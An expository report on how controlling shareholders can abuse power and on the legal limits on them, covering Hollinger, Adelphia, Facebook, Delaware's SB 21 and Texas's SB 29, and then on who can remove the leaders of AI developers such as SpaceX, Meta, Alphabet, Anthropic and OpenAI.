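Enforcement also varies over time. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Public Companies Subsidiaries FY2025* (2025) counts 80 SEC actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2024 and 56 in fiscal 2025, 53 of them in the first half of the year. Its *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* counts five in the first half of fiscal 2026, the fewest for that half in at least 16 years. Corporate misconduct is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year.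 Founder-led dual-class companies are much more common among recent listings than among older ones, so a simple count of cases per company could make them look more law-abiding just because more of their history falls in a period of light enforcement.

### Executives and directors who owe their jobs to the chief executive

Loyal colleagues can make an offense easier to commit and harder to detect. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured how many of a company's top executives and directors had joined during the current chief executive's tenure. Where more had, fraud was more likely, detection was less likely, and boards were less likely to dismiss the chief executive once a fraud came to light. Ties from a shared school, former employer or social club had no significant effect, which suggests that owing one's position to the chief executive is what matters.

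A higher fraud rate and a lower detection rate can cancel out in the observed figures. If 10% of companies with independent-minded executives commit fraud and investigators catch half of them, the observed rate is 5%. The observed rate is also 5% if 15% of companies full of the chief executive's appointees commit fraud and investigators catch a third of them.

A chief executive who has served for ten years may have hired the finance chief and the head of legal affairs and helped to choose most of the directors, with or without super-voting shares. Founders tend to stay longer than other chief executives, so they have more time to make these appointments. Super-voting shares made little difference to founders' tenure in Adams and Ferreira's data, so they probably do not give the typical founder much more time. But a founder with a majority of the votes can replace directors who ask awkward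 questions without waiting for them to retire.

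## Cases of abuse by controlling insiders and the legal limits on them

Shareholders who cannot vote a controller out depend largely on courts and regulators for protection. Juries convicted the controllers of Hollinger International and Adelphia of fraud. Disputes at Facebook ended in settlements or a change of plan, and no court decided whether its founder had broken the law.

### Hollinger International

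Conrad Black controlled Hollinger International, the publisher of the Chicago Sun-Times and London's Daily Telegraph, through a chain of companies. Hollinger Inc. held 30.3% of International's equity and, through ten-vote shares, 72.8% of its votes. A private company, Ravelston, owned about 78% of Hollinger Inc., and Black owned over 65% of Ravelston. Black's share of International's equity was therefore about 15% (0.303 × 0.78 × 0.65), which matches the estimate by the trial judge, Strine (2004), in *Hollinger International v. Black*. If International overpaid Ravelston by $100, Black lost about $15 through his stake in International and gained about $65 through his stake in Ravelston.

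Much of the money left Hollinger International as management fees to Ravelston. Black and his colleagues also took "non-compete" payments when International sold newspapers, supposedly in return for promising not to compete with the buyer. They bought some of International's newspapers cheaply through their own companies. The Hollinger International Special Committee's *Report of Investigation* (2004) puts the total at more than $400 million over seven years, equal to 95.2% of the company's adjusted net income. The committee was suing Black and others for $1.25 billion at the time, so the total is one side's estimate. The Delaware and criminal cases covered only part of that amount.

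The investigation began in May 2003, when an outside shareholder, the investment firm Tweedy Browne, demanded that the board look into more than $70 million of non-compete payments. Black had hand-picked most of the outside directors, who included the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, but the board formed a special committee with the power to sue. The committee found no evidence that the board or its audit committee had approved any non-compete agreements. In November 2003 Black agreed to resign as chief executive, repay the money and lead a search for a deal that would benefit all shareholders. According to Strine, Black feared that the independent directors would strip him of his offices and report him to the SEC before he could remove them.

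Black broke the agreement almost immediately. David and Frederick Barclay had asked about buying the Telegraph, and he secretly steered them toward buying Hollinger Inc. from him instead, which would give them control of International. When the directors considered blocking the sale, he threatened to remove the entire board. He then used Hollinger Inc.'s votes to rewrite International's bylaws so that major decisions needed every director's consent, and to abolish the committee handling the Barclays' bid.

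Strine ruled that the new bylaws complied with the statute but had no effect because Black had adopted them for an inequitable purpose. He stopped the sale and later ordered Black and Hollinger Inc. to pay almost $30 million plus interest. In *Black, et al. v. Hollinger, et al* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the rulings. Black had enough votes to replace the directors, but the court would not let him use those votes to breach his duty.

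The criminal case against Black had a less clear result. In 2007 a Chicago jury convicted him of three counts of fraud and one of obstructing justice, and the judge sentenced him to more than six years in prison. Prosecutors had relied partly on "honest services" fraud, the theory that executives had deprived the company of their loyal service. In 2010 the US Supreme Court limited that offense to bribes and kickbacks and sent the case back. The appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Posner (*United States v. Black*, 2010), reversed two of the fraud convictions. It upheld the obstruction conviction and the third fraud conviction, which concerned payments of $600,000. A judge then cut the sentence to three years, according to PBS's *Trump pardons ex-media mogul who wrote flattering book about him*.

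President Trump pardoned Black in 2019. The White House said in its *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Clemency* that the Supreme Court had overturned almost all the charges. In fact, two of the four convictions had survived. The pardon did not affect the civil cases. The SEC (2013) had obtained a judgment that required Black to pay about $4.1 million and barred him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Black consented to it without denying the allegations. CFO reported that Hollinger Inc. had earlier settled with the SEC for more than $21 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

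### Adelphia

John Rigas founded Adelphia, which became the sixth-largest cable television company in the United States, and took it public in 1986. Share counts in the first indictment by a Southern District of New York grand jury, *United States v. Rigas*, imply that his family had about 23% of the equity and 63% of the votes in January 2002. Public shareholders could elect only one of the nine directors, and five were family members. According to the SEC (2002), John's son Timothy was finance chief and, until June 2001, also chaired the audit committee that was supposed to check his work. Stock exchange rules no longer allow a finance chief to chair the audit committee, even at controlled companies.

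Adelphia pooled its cash with that of other companies the Rigas family owned. A family member or the vice president of finance could approve a withdrawal for the family's benefit, and nobody signed a promissory note. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Rigas v. United States* says John and Timothy Rigas took well over $200 million from this pool, mostly to repay the family's margin loans. More than $3 million paid for a film a relative was making.

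A larger part of the fraud helped the family keep control. Adelphia needed money for acquisitions and new equipment, and each sale of shares to the public threatened to dilute the family's votes. Its loan agreements also treated a loss of family control as a default. The family therefore bought $1.6 billion of new shares and other securities, buying whenever the public did, and Adelphia told investors that these purchases brought in fresh cash.

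In the earlier purchases, the Rigas family borrowed money to pay Adelphia, then had Adelphia use that money to repay other family debts. In the later purchases, the family paid no cash. Employees moved some of Adelphia's bank debt onto the books of a family company and counted this as payment, but Adelphia still had to repay the banks if the family company did not. In *United States v. Rigas*, Judge Wesley (2007) describes how the same method hid the family's other debts to Adelphia.

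Adelphia's auditor, Deloitte & Touche, had approved how the company accounted for these joint loans. In March 2002, on Deloitte's recommendation, Adelphia disclosed about $2.3 billion of them in a footnote on the last page of a press release. Next TV's *Adelphia sleuth jumps ship* reports that more than half a dozen analysts on the company's conference call ignored the footnote before Oren Cohen of Merrill Lynch asked what assets backed the loans. Timothy Rigas could not answer. The shares fell by about 25% that day, and Adelphia filed for bankruptcy in June.

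The SEC alleged that the family secretly took another $174 million after the disclosure. In May, family members resigned at the request of a special committee of directors, even though they still had about 60% of the votes. They also agreed to let the committee vote their shares, as Next TV's *Rigases All Leave Adelphia Board* reported. As at Uber and WeWork, voting control was little help to insiders once the company was in serious trouble.

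In 2004 a jury convicted John and Timothy Rigas of conspiracy, securities fraud and bank fraud but acquitted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced John to 15 years and Timothy to 20. The appeals court overturned one of each man's 18 convictions in 2007, and the trial judge then reduced John's sentence to 12 years and Timothy's to 17. In 2016 a judge granted John early release because he had cancer, and Timothy left prison in 2019. The jury could not agree on John's son Michael, who later pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received probation.

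UPI (2005) reported that under a settlement with federal authorities, Adelphia paid $715 million into a fund for defrauded investors and the family forfeited more than $1.5 billion in assets.

### Facebook's share plan and privacy breaches

In April 2016 Facebook proposed to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they owned. Mark Zuckerberg wanted to give away most of his fortune, and the plan would have let him sell or donate much more of his stock without losing control. Zuckerberg's own votes were enough to approve the plan at that year's shareholder meeting.

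A committee of three outside directors negotiated with Mark Zuckerberg over the terms of Facebook's plan to issue non-voting shares. Shareholders sued in Delaware, alleging that one of the three, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had sent Zuckerberg text messages during the negotiations advising him how to win over the other two. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said he no longer needed it because the share price had risen. Delaware law allows non-voting shares, but no court decided whether the directors breached their duty in the way they approved these.

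The privacy dispute was mainly about harm to users. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, barred Facebook from misleading users about who could see their data. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data that a quiz app had collected on tens of millions of users, most of whom had never used the app. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million.

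The FTC accused Facebook of repeatedly violating the 2012 order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty without admitting wrongdoing. The penalty was a record for a privacy case but only about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members Zuckerberg could not easily remove. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it protected Facebook's executives from further FTC claims.

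Shareholders then sued Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders to make them repay the company for its penalties and legal costs, which the shareholders put at more than $8 billion. They alleged that directors had knowingly let Facebook violate the 2012 order and had agreed to a larger penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied this. The trial began in Delaware in July 2025, and the two sides settled on its second day. They later disclosed that the settlement was for $190 million, about 2% of what the shareholders had sought. The claims may have been weak, or the shareholders may only have wanted to avoid the risk of losing.

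### Scandals without super-voting founders

These cases show how controllers can abuse their power, but not how often they do. They are well known because something went wrong, whereas a founder who had the votes to rewrite the bylaws but never did would leave no court record. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to study all controlled companies, including those with no reported abuse, and compare them with similar companies that have no controlling shareholder.

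Enron and WorldCom, two of the largest frauds of the same period, had no founder with super-voting shares. According to Next TV's *Where the Rigases went wrong*, WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, first had the company guarantee his bank loans and then borrowed $374.7 million from it directly. The article compares this to the Rigas family's use of Adelphia to pay for its shares. An executive can therefore get similar favors from a board without controlling who is elected to it.

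Control still affected how the misconduct happened and ended. Black could try to rewrite the bylaws by himself, and the Rigas family committed fraud partly to keep its majority. At both companies, the abuse came to light because an outsider noticed payments or debts that the company had at least partly disclosed. Neither company's outside directors had stopped it earlier.

### Duties and fairness review in Delaware

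Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to make informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A controlling shareholder who uses control over the company also owes it a duty of loyalty. Shareholders usually enforce these duties through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

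For most decisions, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule. They do not ask whether an acquisition or a new product was wise if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and acted in good faith.

Courts have traditionally applied a much stricter test, called entire fairness, to deals between a company and its controller. They examine the process (who proposed the deal, who negotiated it and what they knew) and the price. If shareholders show that the controller was on both sides of the deal, the defendants normally have to prove that the process and the price were fair. The Hollinger committee pointed out that this test matters more when a controller owns little equity.

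A company can make a deal with its controller more like one between unrelated parties in two ways. A committee of independent directors can negotiate for the company, with the power to refuse the deal, and the other shareholders can vote on it separately. In its 2024 ruling on Match Group, the owner of Tinder, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule applied only if the company had used both methods. If it had used only one, the court would still review the deal's fairness, but the shareholders would have to prove that the deal was unfair.

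### Delaware's SB 21

Delaware changed these rules in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21, usually called SB 21. The legislature acted after rulings such as Match had widened fairness review and caused concern among companies, according to Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). One of the two methods is now enough for most deals with a controller:

| How the company approved the deal | After the 2024 Match ruling | Under SB 21 |
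|---|---|---|
| Neither method | Defendants must prove fairness | Defendants must prove fairness |
| Independent committee only | Shareholders must prove unfairness | Protected, unless the deal takes the company private |
| Vote of the other shareholders only | Shareholders must prove unfairness | Protected, unless the deal takes the company private |
| Both methods | Business judgment rule | Protected |

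Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that courts cannot undo a protected deal or award damages against the controller or directors over it. The committee must still know the important facts and act in good faith. But SB 21 also makes the committee's independence harder to challenge, because the court must presume that a director is independent of the controller if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's test.

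Under SB 21, the committee's approval could have been enough to protect a share plan like Facebook's, unless shareholders could prove that a member was really working for Zuckerberg. SB 21 also narrows the company records that shareholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, which rarely include text messages like Andreessen's.

The law also defines who counts as a controller. A shareholder without a majority of the votes or the right to choose most of the board now qualifies only with at least a third of the votes and real power over management. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that this leaves out many founders who run their companies with fewer votes. Elon Musk had 21.9% of Tesla's votes when a Delaware judge treated him as its controller and canceled his 2018 pay award. The state's Supreme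 Court restored the award in December 2025. The median chief executive in Aran and colleagues' dual-class group would also fall well below the new threshold. Courts can still apply fairness review to such an executive as an officer or director, but the executive no longer has a controller's duties.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after Clearway bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced the powers of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, and had unlawfully taken away claims over past deals. SB 21 applies to earlier transactions unless a lawsuit was pending by February 17, 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in February 2026. It reasoned that Rutledge could still sue over the deal, though under less favorable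 rules, and had no right to keep the old ones.

### Texas's limits on shareholder suits

Texas went further than Delaware with SB 29, which took effect in May 2025. A listed Texas company can bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a threshold it sets, up to 3% of its stock. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but at 3% of a company worth $1 trillion, they would need $30 billion of stock. Tweedy Browne was one of Hollinger's largest shareholders, but most investors who spot a suspicious payment own far less than 3%.

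Shareholders who can sue must also overcome a statutory version of the business judgment rule by giving specific evidence of fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Companies can require shareholders to sue in particular Texas courts without a jury. Tesla, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, adopted the 3% limit, and SpaceX relies on Texas law and mandatory arbitration.

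### The dispute over Controllers Unbound

In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue that Delaware relaxed its rules to protect its position as the leading state for incorporation, and that this will harm public investors. They identify six ways controllers could take more private benefits. They expect investors to lose more than controllers gain, which would reduce the total value of companies. They also expect controlled companies to become more common over time, because control will be worth more to those who have it.

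The earlier incentive argument helps explain the prediction. Suppose a controller with a tenth of the equity can have the company overpay the controller's own business by $100 million. The controller bears $10 million of the cost and so gains $90 million. If a court is 60% likely to order full repayment, the expected gain is $36 million. If weaker rules reduce that chance to 20%, the expected gain doubles to $72 million. When repayment is the only penalty, the controller can still expect to gain unless detection is certain. A small fall in the chance of a successful suit can therefore matter where criminal charges and damage to the controller's reputation are unlikely.

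Defenders of SB 21 reply that Delaware's courts had gone too far. To avoid a trial over fairness, a company needed both an independent committee and a shareholder vote, even for a fairly routine deal with a controller. Critics of the old rules say this encouraged lawsuits over fair transactions and drove companies such as Tesla to other states. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, points to support from business and to the fees Delaware earns from companies incorporated there. Those fees also give the state a reason to please the people who decide where a company incorporates, including the controller if it has one.

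The two sides also disagree about what the old law was. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that several recent rulings, including Match and the one on Musk's pay, broke with Delaware's traditional approach. Travis Laster, a Court of Chancery judge, replies that fairness review was never limited to a few kinds of deal and that controllers have long owed duties when they vote, according to *Controlling Stockholders* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com Blog. The Hollinger ruling on Black's bylaws supports Laster's point about voting.

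In slides from June 2026, Bebchuk and Kastiel take Delaware's weaker rules as given and analyze the likely harm, without trying to settle whether Delaware needed to act. Their work therefore does not show that the old rules were better overall, which would also require estimating the cost of excessive lawsuits. It also does not measure actual losses, since SB 21 was less than a year old when they published their work. Fisch (2026), commenting on their paper, agreed that controllers now play a role in many economically important companies.

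Both sides could accept a stronger committee as an alternative to more litigation. *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) discusses giving the other shareholders a say over the directors who review a controller's deals. Those directors would then have less reason to fear the controller, but they would still depend on managers for much of their information, as Hollinger's directors did.

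### Protection for people who own no shares

Fairness review, independent committees and votes by other shareholders all limit what a controller can take from the company. They do not prevent the controller and the other shareholders from both profiting by harming customers, workers or the public. Even a committee that negotiated perfectly for Facebook's shareholders would have had no duty to get better privacy terms for Facebook's users.

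| Legal tool | Who can use it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent committee | Directors | Shareholders |
| Separate vote on a deal | The other shareholders | Shareholders |
| Fairness review | Shareholders who sue | Shareholders |
| Suit over failure to prevent law-breaking | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Shareholders directly, others indirectly |
| SEC enforcement | The SEC | Investors, including lenders |
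| Privacy, safety and competition law | Regulators and sometimes those harmed | Customers, workers and the public |

Delaware's duty of loyalty gives people outside the company some indirect protection, because directors breach it if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. Shareholders relied on this rule in the Facebook privacy suit, but users could not bring that suit, and the $190 million settlement was for the company. Users had to bring their own case over Cambridge Analytica, which Meta settled for $725 million. The FTC's $5 billion penalty went to the US Treasury.

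When only shareholders can enforce a duty, its effect also depends on whether they have a reason to sue. If the company earns more from breaking the law than it pays in penalties, it has no net loss for them to recover. If the controller owns every share, there is no other shareholder to bring the case.

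## Who can remove the leaders of AI developers

A company's board normally chooses its leader. Courts can undo some of what a controller does, but they rarely make that choice. The main AI developers differ in who chooses the board. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, each have one person with the deciding votes. At Alphabet, two founders have the deciding votes if they vote together. Anthropic's seven founders elect some of its directors and a trust elects the others. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board.

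### SpaceX

SpaceX sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, to the public. Elon Musk and a small group of insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that Musk would remain chief executive and chief technical officer after the listing and would chair a nine-member board.

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes range from 79% to 85%. The most reliable is about 82.4%, his share after the offering, which Fortune (2026) took from an amended prospectus. The 79% figure comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), which described an earlier version of the prospectus in April and put his equity at about 42%. The 85% figure, in the headline of JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026), appears to be an outside estimate, but the article gives the filing's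 count as just over 82%.

A founder's share of the votes depends on how many shares of each class exist and who holds them. If Musk's 42% consisted entirely of ten-vote shares and nobody else had any, he would have 87.9% of the votes. His real figure is lower because other insiders also hold Class B stock and some of his own shares are Class A. SpaceX's *S-1/A* attributes about 81.1% of the votes to his Class B shares alone, which is enough to give him secure control.

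SpaceX's rules for electing directors protect Musk further. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board, and the two classes together elect the rest. Musk decides the first vote as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the second as long as he has most of the votes overall.

Under the terms in the filing, Musk would still choose most of the board even if he sold enough shares to lose his majority of all votes. Suppose that Class B shrank to 5% of the company's shares and he owned three-fifths of it. He would have 3% of the equity and about 21% of all votes, so the other shareholders could outvote him only on the second group of directors. The New York Times Company's controlling family has a similar right to choose most of the board.

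SpaceX also has a rule that only Class B shareholders can remove Musk, so its directors cannot dismiss him even temporarily. Musk has the majority in that class, so he could be removed only if he voted for it.

SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and told investors that it intended to use some of the exemptions this allows. It is also a Texas corporation, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), and it requires shareholders to take disputes to private arbitration. The SEC had long discouraged such arbitration clauses in new listings but dropped its objection in September 2025. A SpaceX shareholder with a complaint like the one about Conrad Black's bylaws at Hollinger would have to bring it in private arbitration, under state law friendlier to management.

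The usual argument for this arrangement is that it lets founders pursue long-term plans. SpaceX's board has granted Musk a billion restricted shares that depend on the company reaching a market value of $7.5 trillion and on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Few shareholders would wait that long if they could cancel the plan. Musk has had less protection at Tesla, where he held only about a fifth of the votes in 2018.

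Critics object that the protection founder control gives a leader would also cover a bad plan or misconduct. Musk's power to choose most of the board depends on the shares he owns and has no fixed end date. The Council of Institutional Investors wants a seven-year limit on such control.

### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025, with 13% to 14% of its equity. All shareholders, including holders of Meta's ten-vote shares, elect the whole board together every year, so Zuckerberg's votes decide the result. The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace its members.

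Zuckerberg would lose his majority of the votes if he sold or gave away enough ten-vote shares, but Meta's directors would then be harder to remove. Under the company's charter, once the ten-vote class has less than half of the votes, the board divides into three groups, and only one comes up for election each year. Outside shareholders would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the directors.

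Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and Zuckerberg's votes have defeated them. Shareholders also raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Critics see the settlement as a result of Zuckerberg's ability to ignore other shareholders. But a board answerable to those shareholders might not have acted sooner, because the products were profitable.

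At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each had roughly a quarter of the votes in 2025. Together they had about 52% of the votes and around 6% of the equity, so they can elect the whole board if they agree. If they disagree, the other shareholders decide between them. A fairly small sale by either could end their joint majority, unless other holders of ten-vote shares sold at the same time.

Page and Brin, who control Alphabet, gave up their executive jobs in 2019, when Sundar Pichai became chief executive. They can therefore have the chief executive dismissed for poor results or misconduct without giving up anything themselves. Shareholder votes have an even less direct effect on who heads Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, because it is a subsidiary whose leaders Alphabet's management can replace.

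When Google listed in 2004, the founders told investors that the share structure would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence the company, and that this would protect long-term projects. Since then, critics have complained mainly about the non-voting shares Google began issuing in 2014, which preserve the founders' share of the votes.

### The founders' votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO closed on November 20, 2026, at $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

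- Class A, which the public can buy, carries one vote per share.
- Class N has the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A company that the seven co-founders formed, Founder LLC, holds it.
- Class T is a single share with which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. It also has no claim on profits.
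- Class E belongs to employees other than the co-founders and has votes on a few limited matters.

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, even though the founders' share elects only a minority of its board.

Chief executive Dario Amodei controls the Class F share jointly with the six other members of Founder LLC: his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members directs the vote, so any four of the seven can decide it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

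If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the public's votes. For example, if the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favor of a new director, the Class F votes do too, and the director wins. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore let ordinary shareholders decide, when they otherwise can't change any result.

The founders' equity is small compared with their votes, and it may become much smaller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. These figures imply that the seven founders together own about 10% of the company, or 1.4% each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them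 with about 2% of the company. The terms let them give away 98% while keeping the vote, which would leave them with about 0.2%.

The founders' control depends on how many of them remain in the LLC. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The founders' 50.1% doesn't fall when the company issues new shares, and it doesn't shrink gradually as they sell.

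The Class F share expires once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The filing provides for successors to founders, so the share could last beyond the original seven. As members leave, fewer people are needed to direct the vote. With three members left, two could direct 50.1% of the votes.

Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests. Critics such as Wise reply that shareholders have to trust the founders to be good stewards, since they cannot vote to change who holds power.

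### The trust's power over Anthropic's board

The trust has five trustee seats, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and shareholders have no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, so those who wanted a colleague to leave could wait for the term to end.

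Unlike the founders of an ordinary dual-class company, Anthropic's founders can't replace a majority of the directors who might dismiss one of them. If the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the founders could replace only the other three. Amodei could still stay on the board with the founders' support. He would apparently also remain a member of Founder LLC if he hadn't quit or been dismissed for cause.

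The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is weaker in practice than it appears, because the trust needs extra approval to fill one of the four, the "designated" director's seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

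In a dispute, then, the trust can be sure of only three seats, the same number that the general vote fills. The staff could determine who becomes the designated director, who could in turn decide whether the chief executive stays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. It first had a majority of the board in April 2026, as Kingston notes, but one of its directors resigned in May. The seat was still empty in October, leaving three trust directors and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would have had such a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would still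 not have been enough to pass it.

The trustees can remove directors who refuse to act, subject to the special rule for the designated seat. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who objected to a model's release would have to persuade directors to stop it, or replace them and hope that the new ones stopped it in time. The trust receives advance notice of some actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Anthropic described this notice, in its original account of the design, as a protection attached to the Class T stock.

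### Can Anthropic's founders or investors weaken the trust?

The founders can't use their 50.1% to abolish the trust's powers. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment that harms the special rights of one class of stock generally needs that class's separate approval, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The charter that loops examined, from shortly before the IPO, also required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes before Class T could become ordinary stock. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect four directors after the founders' share had ended.

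The trust's own rules may be easier to change. In an early critique, AI Lab Watch argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) also reported, in an article about a scholarly paper, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops argued that the public had an interest in seeing it.

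The fewer shares that count toward a supermajority, the easier it is for the founders and other holders of voting stock to reach it together. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting stock. A company lawyer had earlier said that their shares would not count in a vote to rewrite the trust's rules.

Critics disagree about whether investors should be able to abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch treated this power as a weakness because it may make the trust hesitate to oppose investors. The paper that Fortune covered argues that Anthropic's design is better than OpenAI's, mainly because investors can end the trust. If trustees who choose their own successors become careless or self-interested, someone outside the trust can correct them. Both arguments have force. Requiring a large majority protects the trust better than requiring a simple one, but given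 the founders' position, it matters exactly whose votes would count toward that majority.

The trustees' backgrounds are also disputed. Anthropic intends the trust to combine expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to judging AI safety. Such trustees might respond well to fraud or a conflict of interest but struggle to tell whether a chief executive was taking too much risk with a new model.

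Partners without votes can still have influence through their contracts. Several of Anthropic's new shareholders are also its suppliers, and Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts govern when the company can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a private share sale, compared with roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from September 30. Investors and lenders will have less influence over its leaders while it has that much cash.

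### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees it. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has appointed all the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. It holds special rights to do this, so it does not need a majority of the equity. The foundation received about 26% of the company's equity and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors had the rest.

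OpenAI's board can dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the foundation can replace the board if it refuses. Altman received no equity in the restructuring and has no controlling block of votes. Formally, he is much easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg.

The stated purpose of this design is to make the company serve the foundation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, agreed to the restructuring on conditions meant to protect that mission. Under one condition, the foundation's safety committee kept the power to halt model releases.

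One weakness is the overlap between the foundation's board and the board of the company it supervises. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If those directors make a mistake while running the company, they are unlikely to correct it as directors of the foundation. The agreement with Delaware required a little more separation within a year.

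In June 2026 Fortune described an OpenAI IPO as expected. One critic told the magazine that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask the two attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, but the foundation's safeguards would then depend on how firmly they resisted a very valuable company.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board controlled the operating company, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, did not have a seat. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. On November 17 the other four members dismissed Altman on the grounds that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

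Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed it too.

The employees had a financial reason to support Altman, as well as loyalty to him. Investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if most of the staff had left. The directors also gave few details of what Altman had done, so employees and investors had little reason to accept the decision.

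Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Only Adam D'Angelo stayed. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for the new board and found that a breakdown in trust had led to it. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

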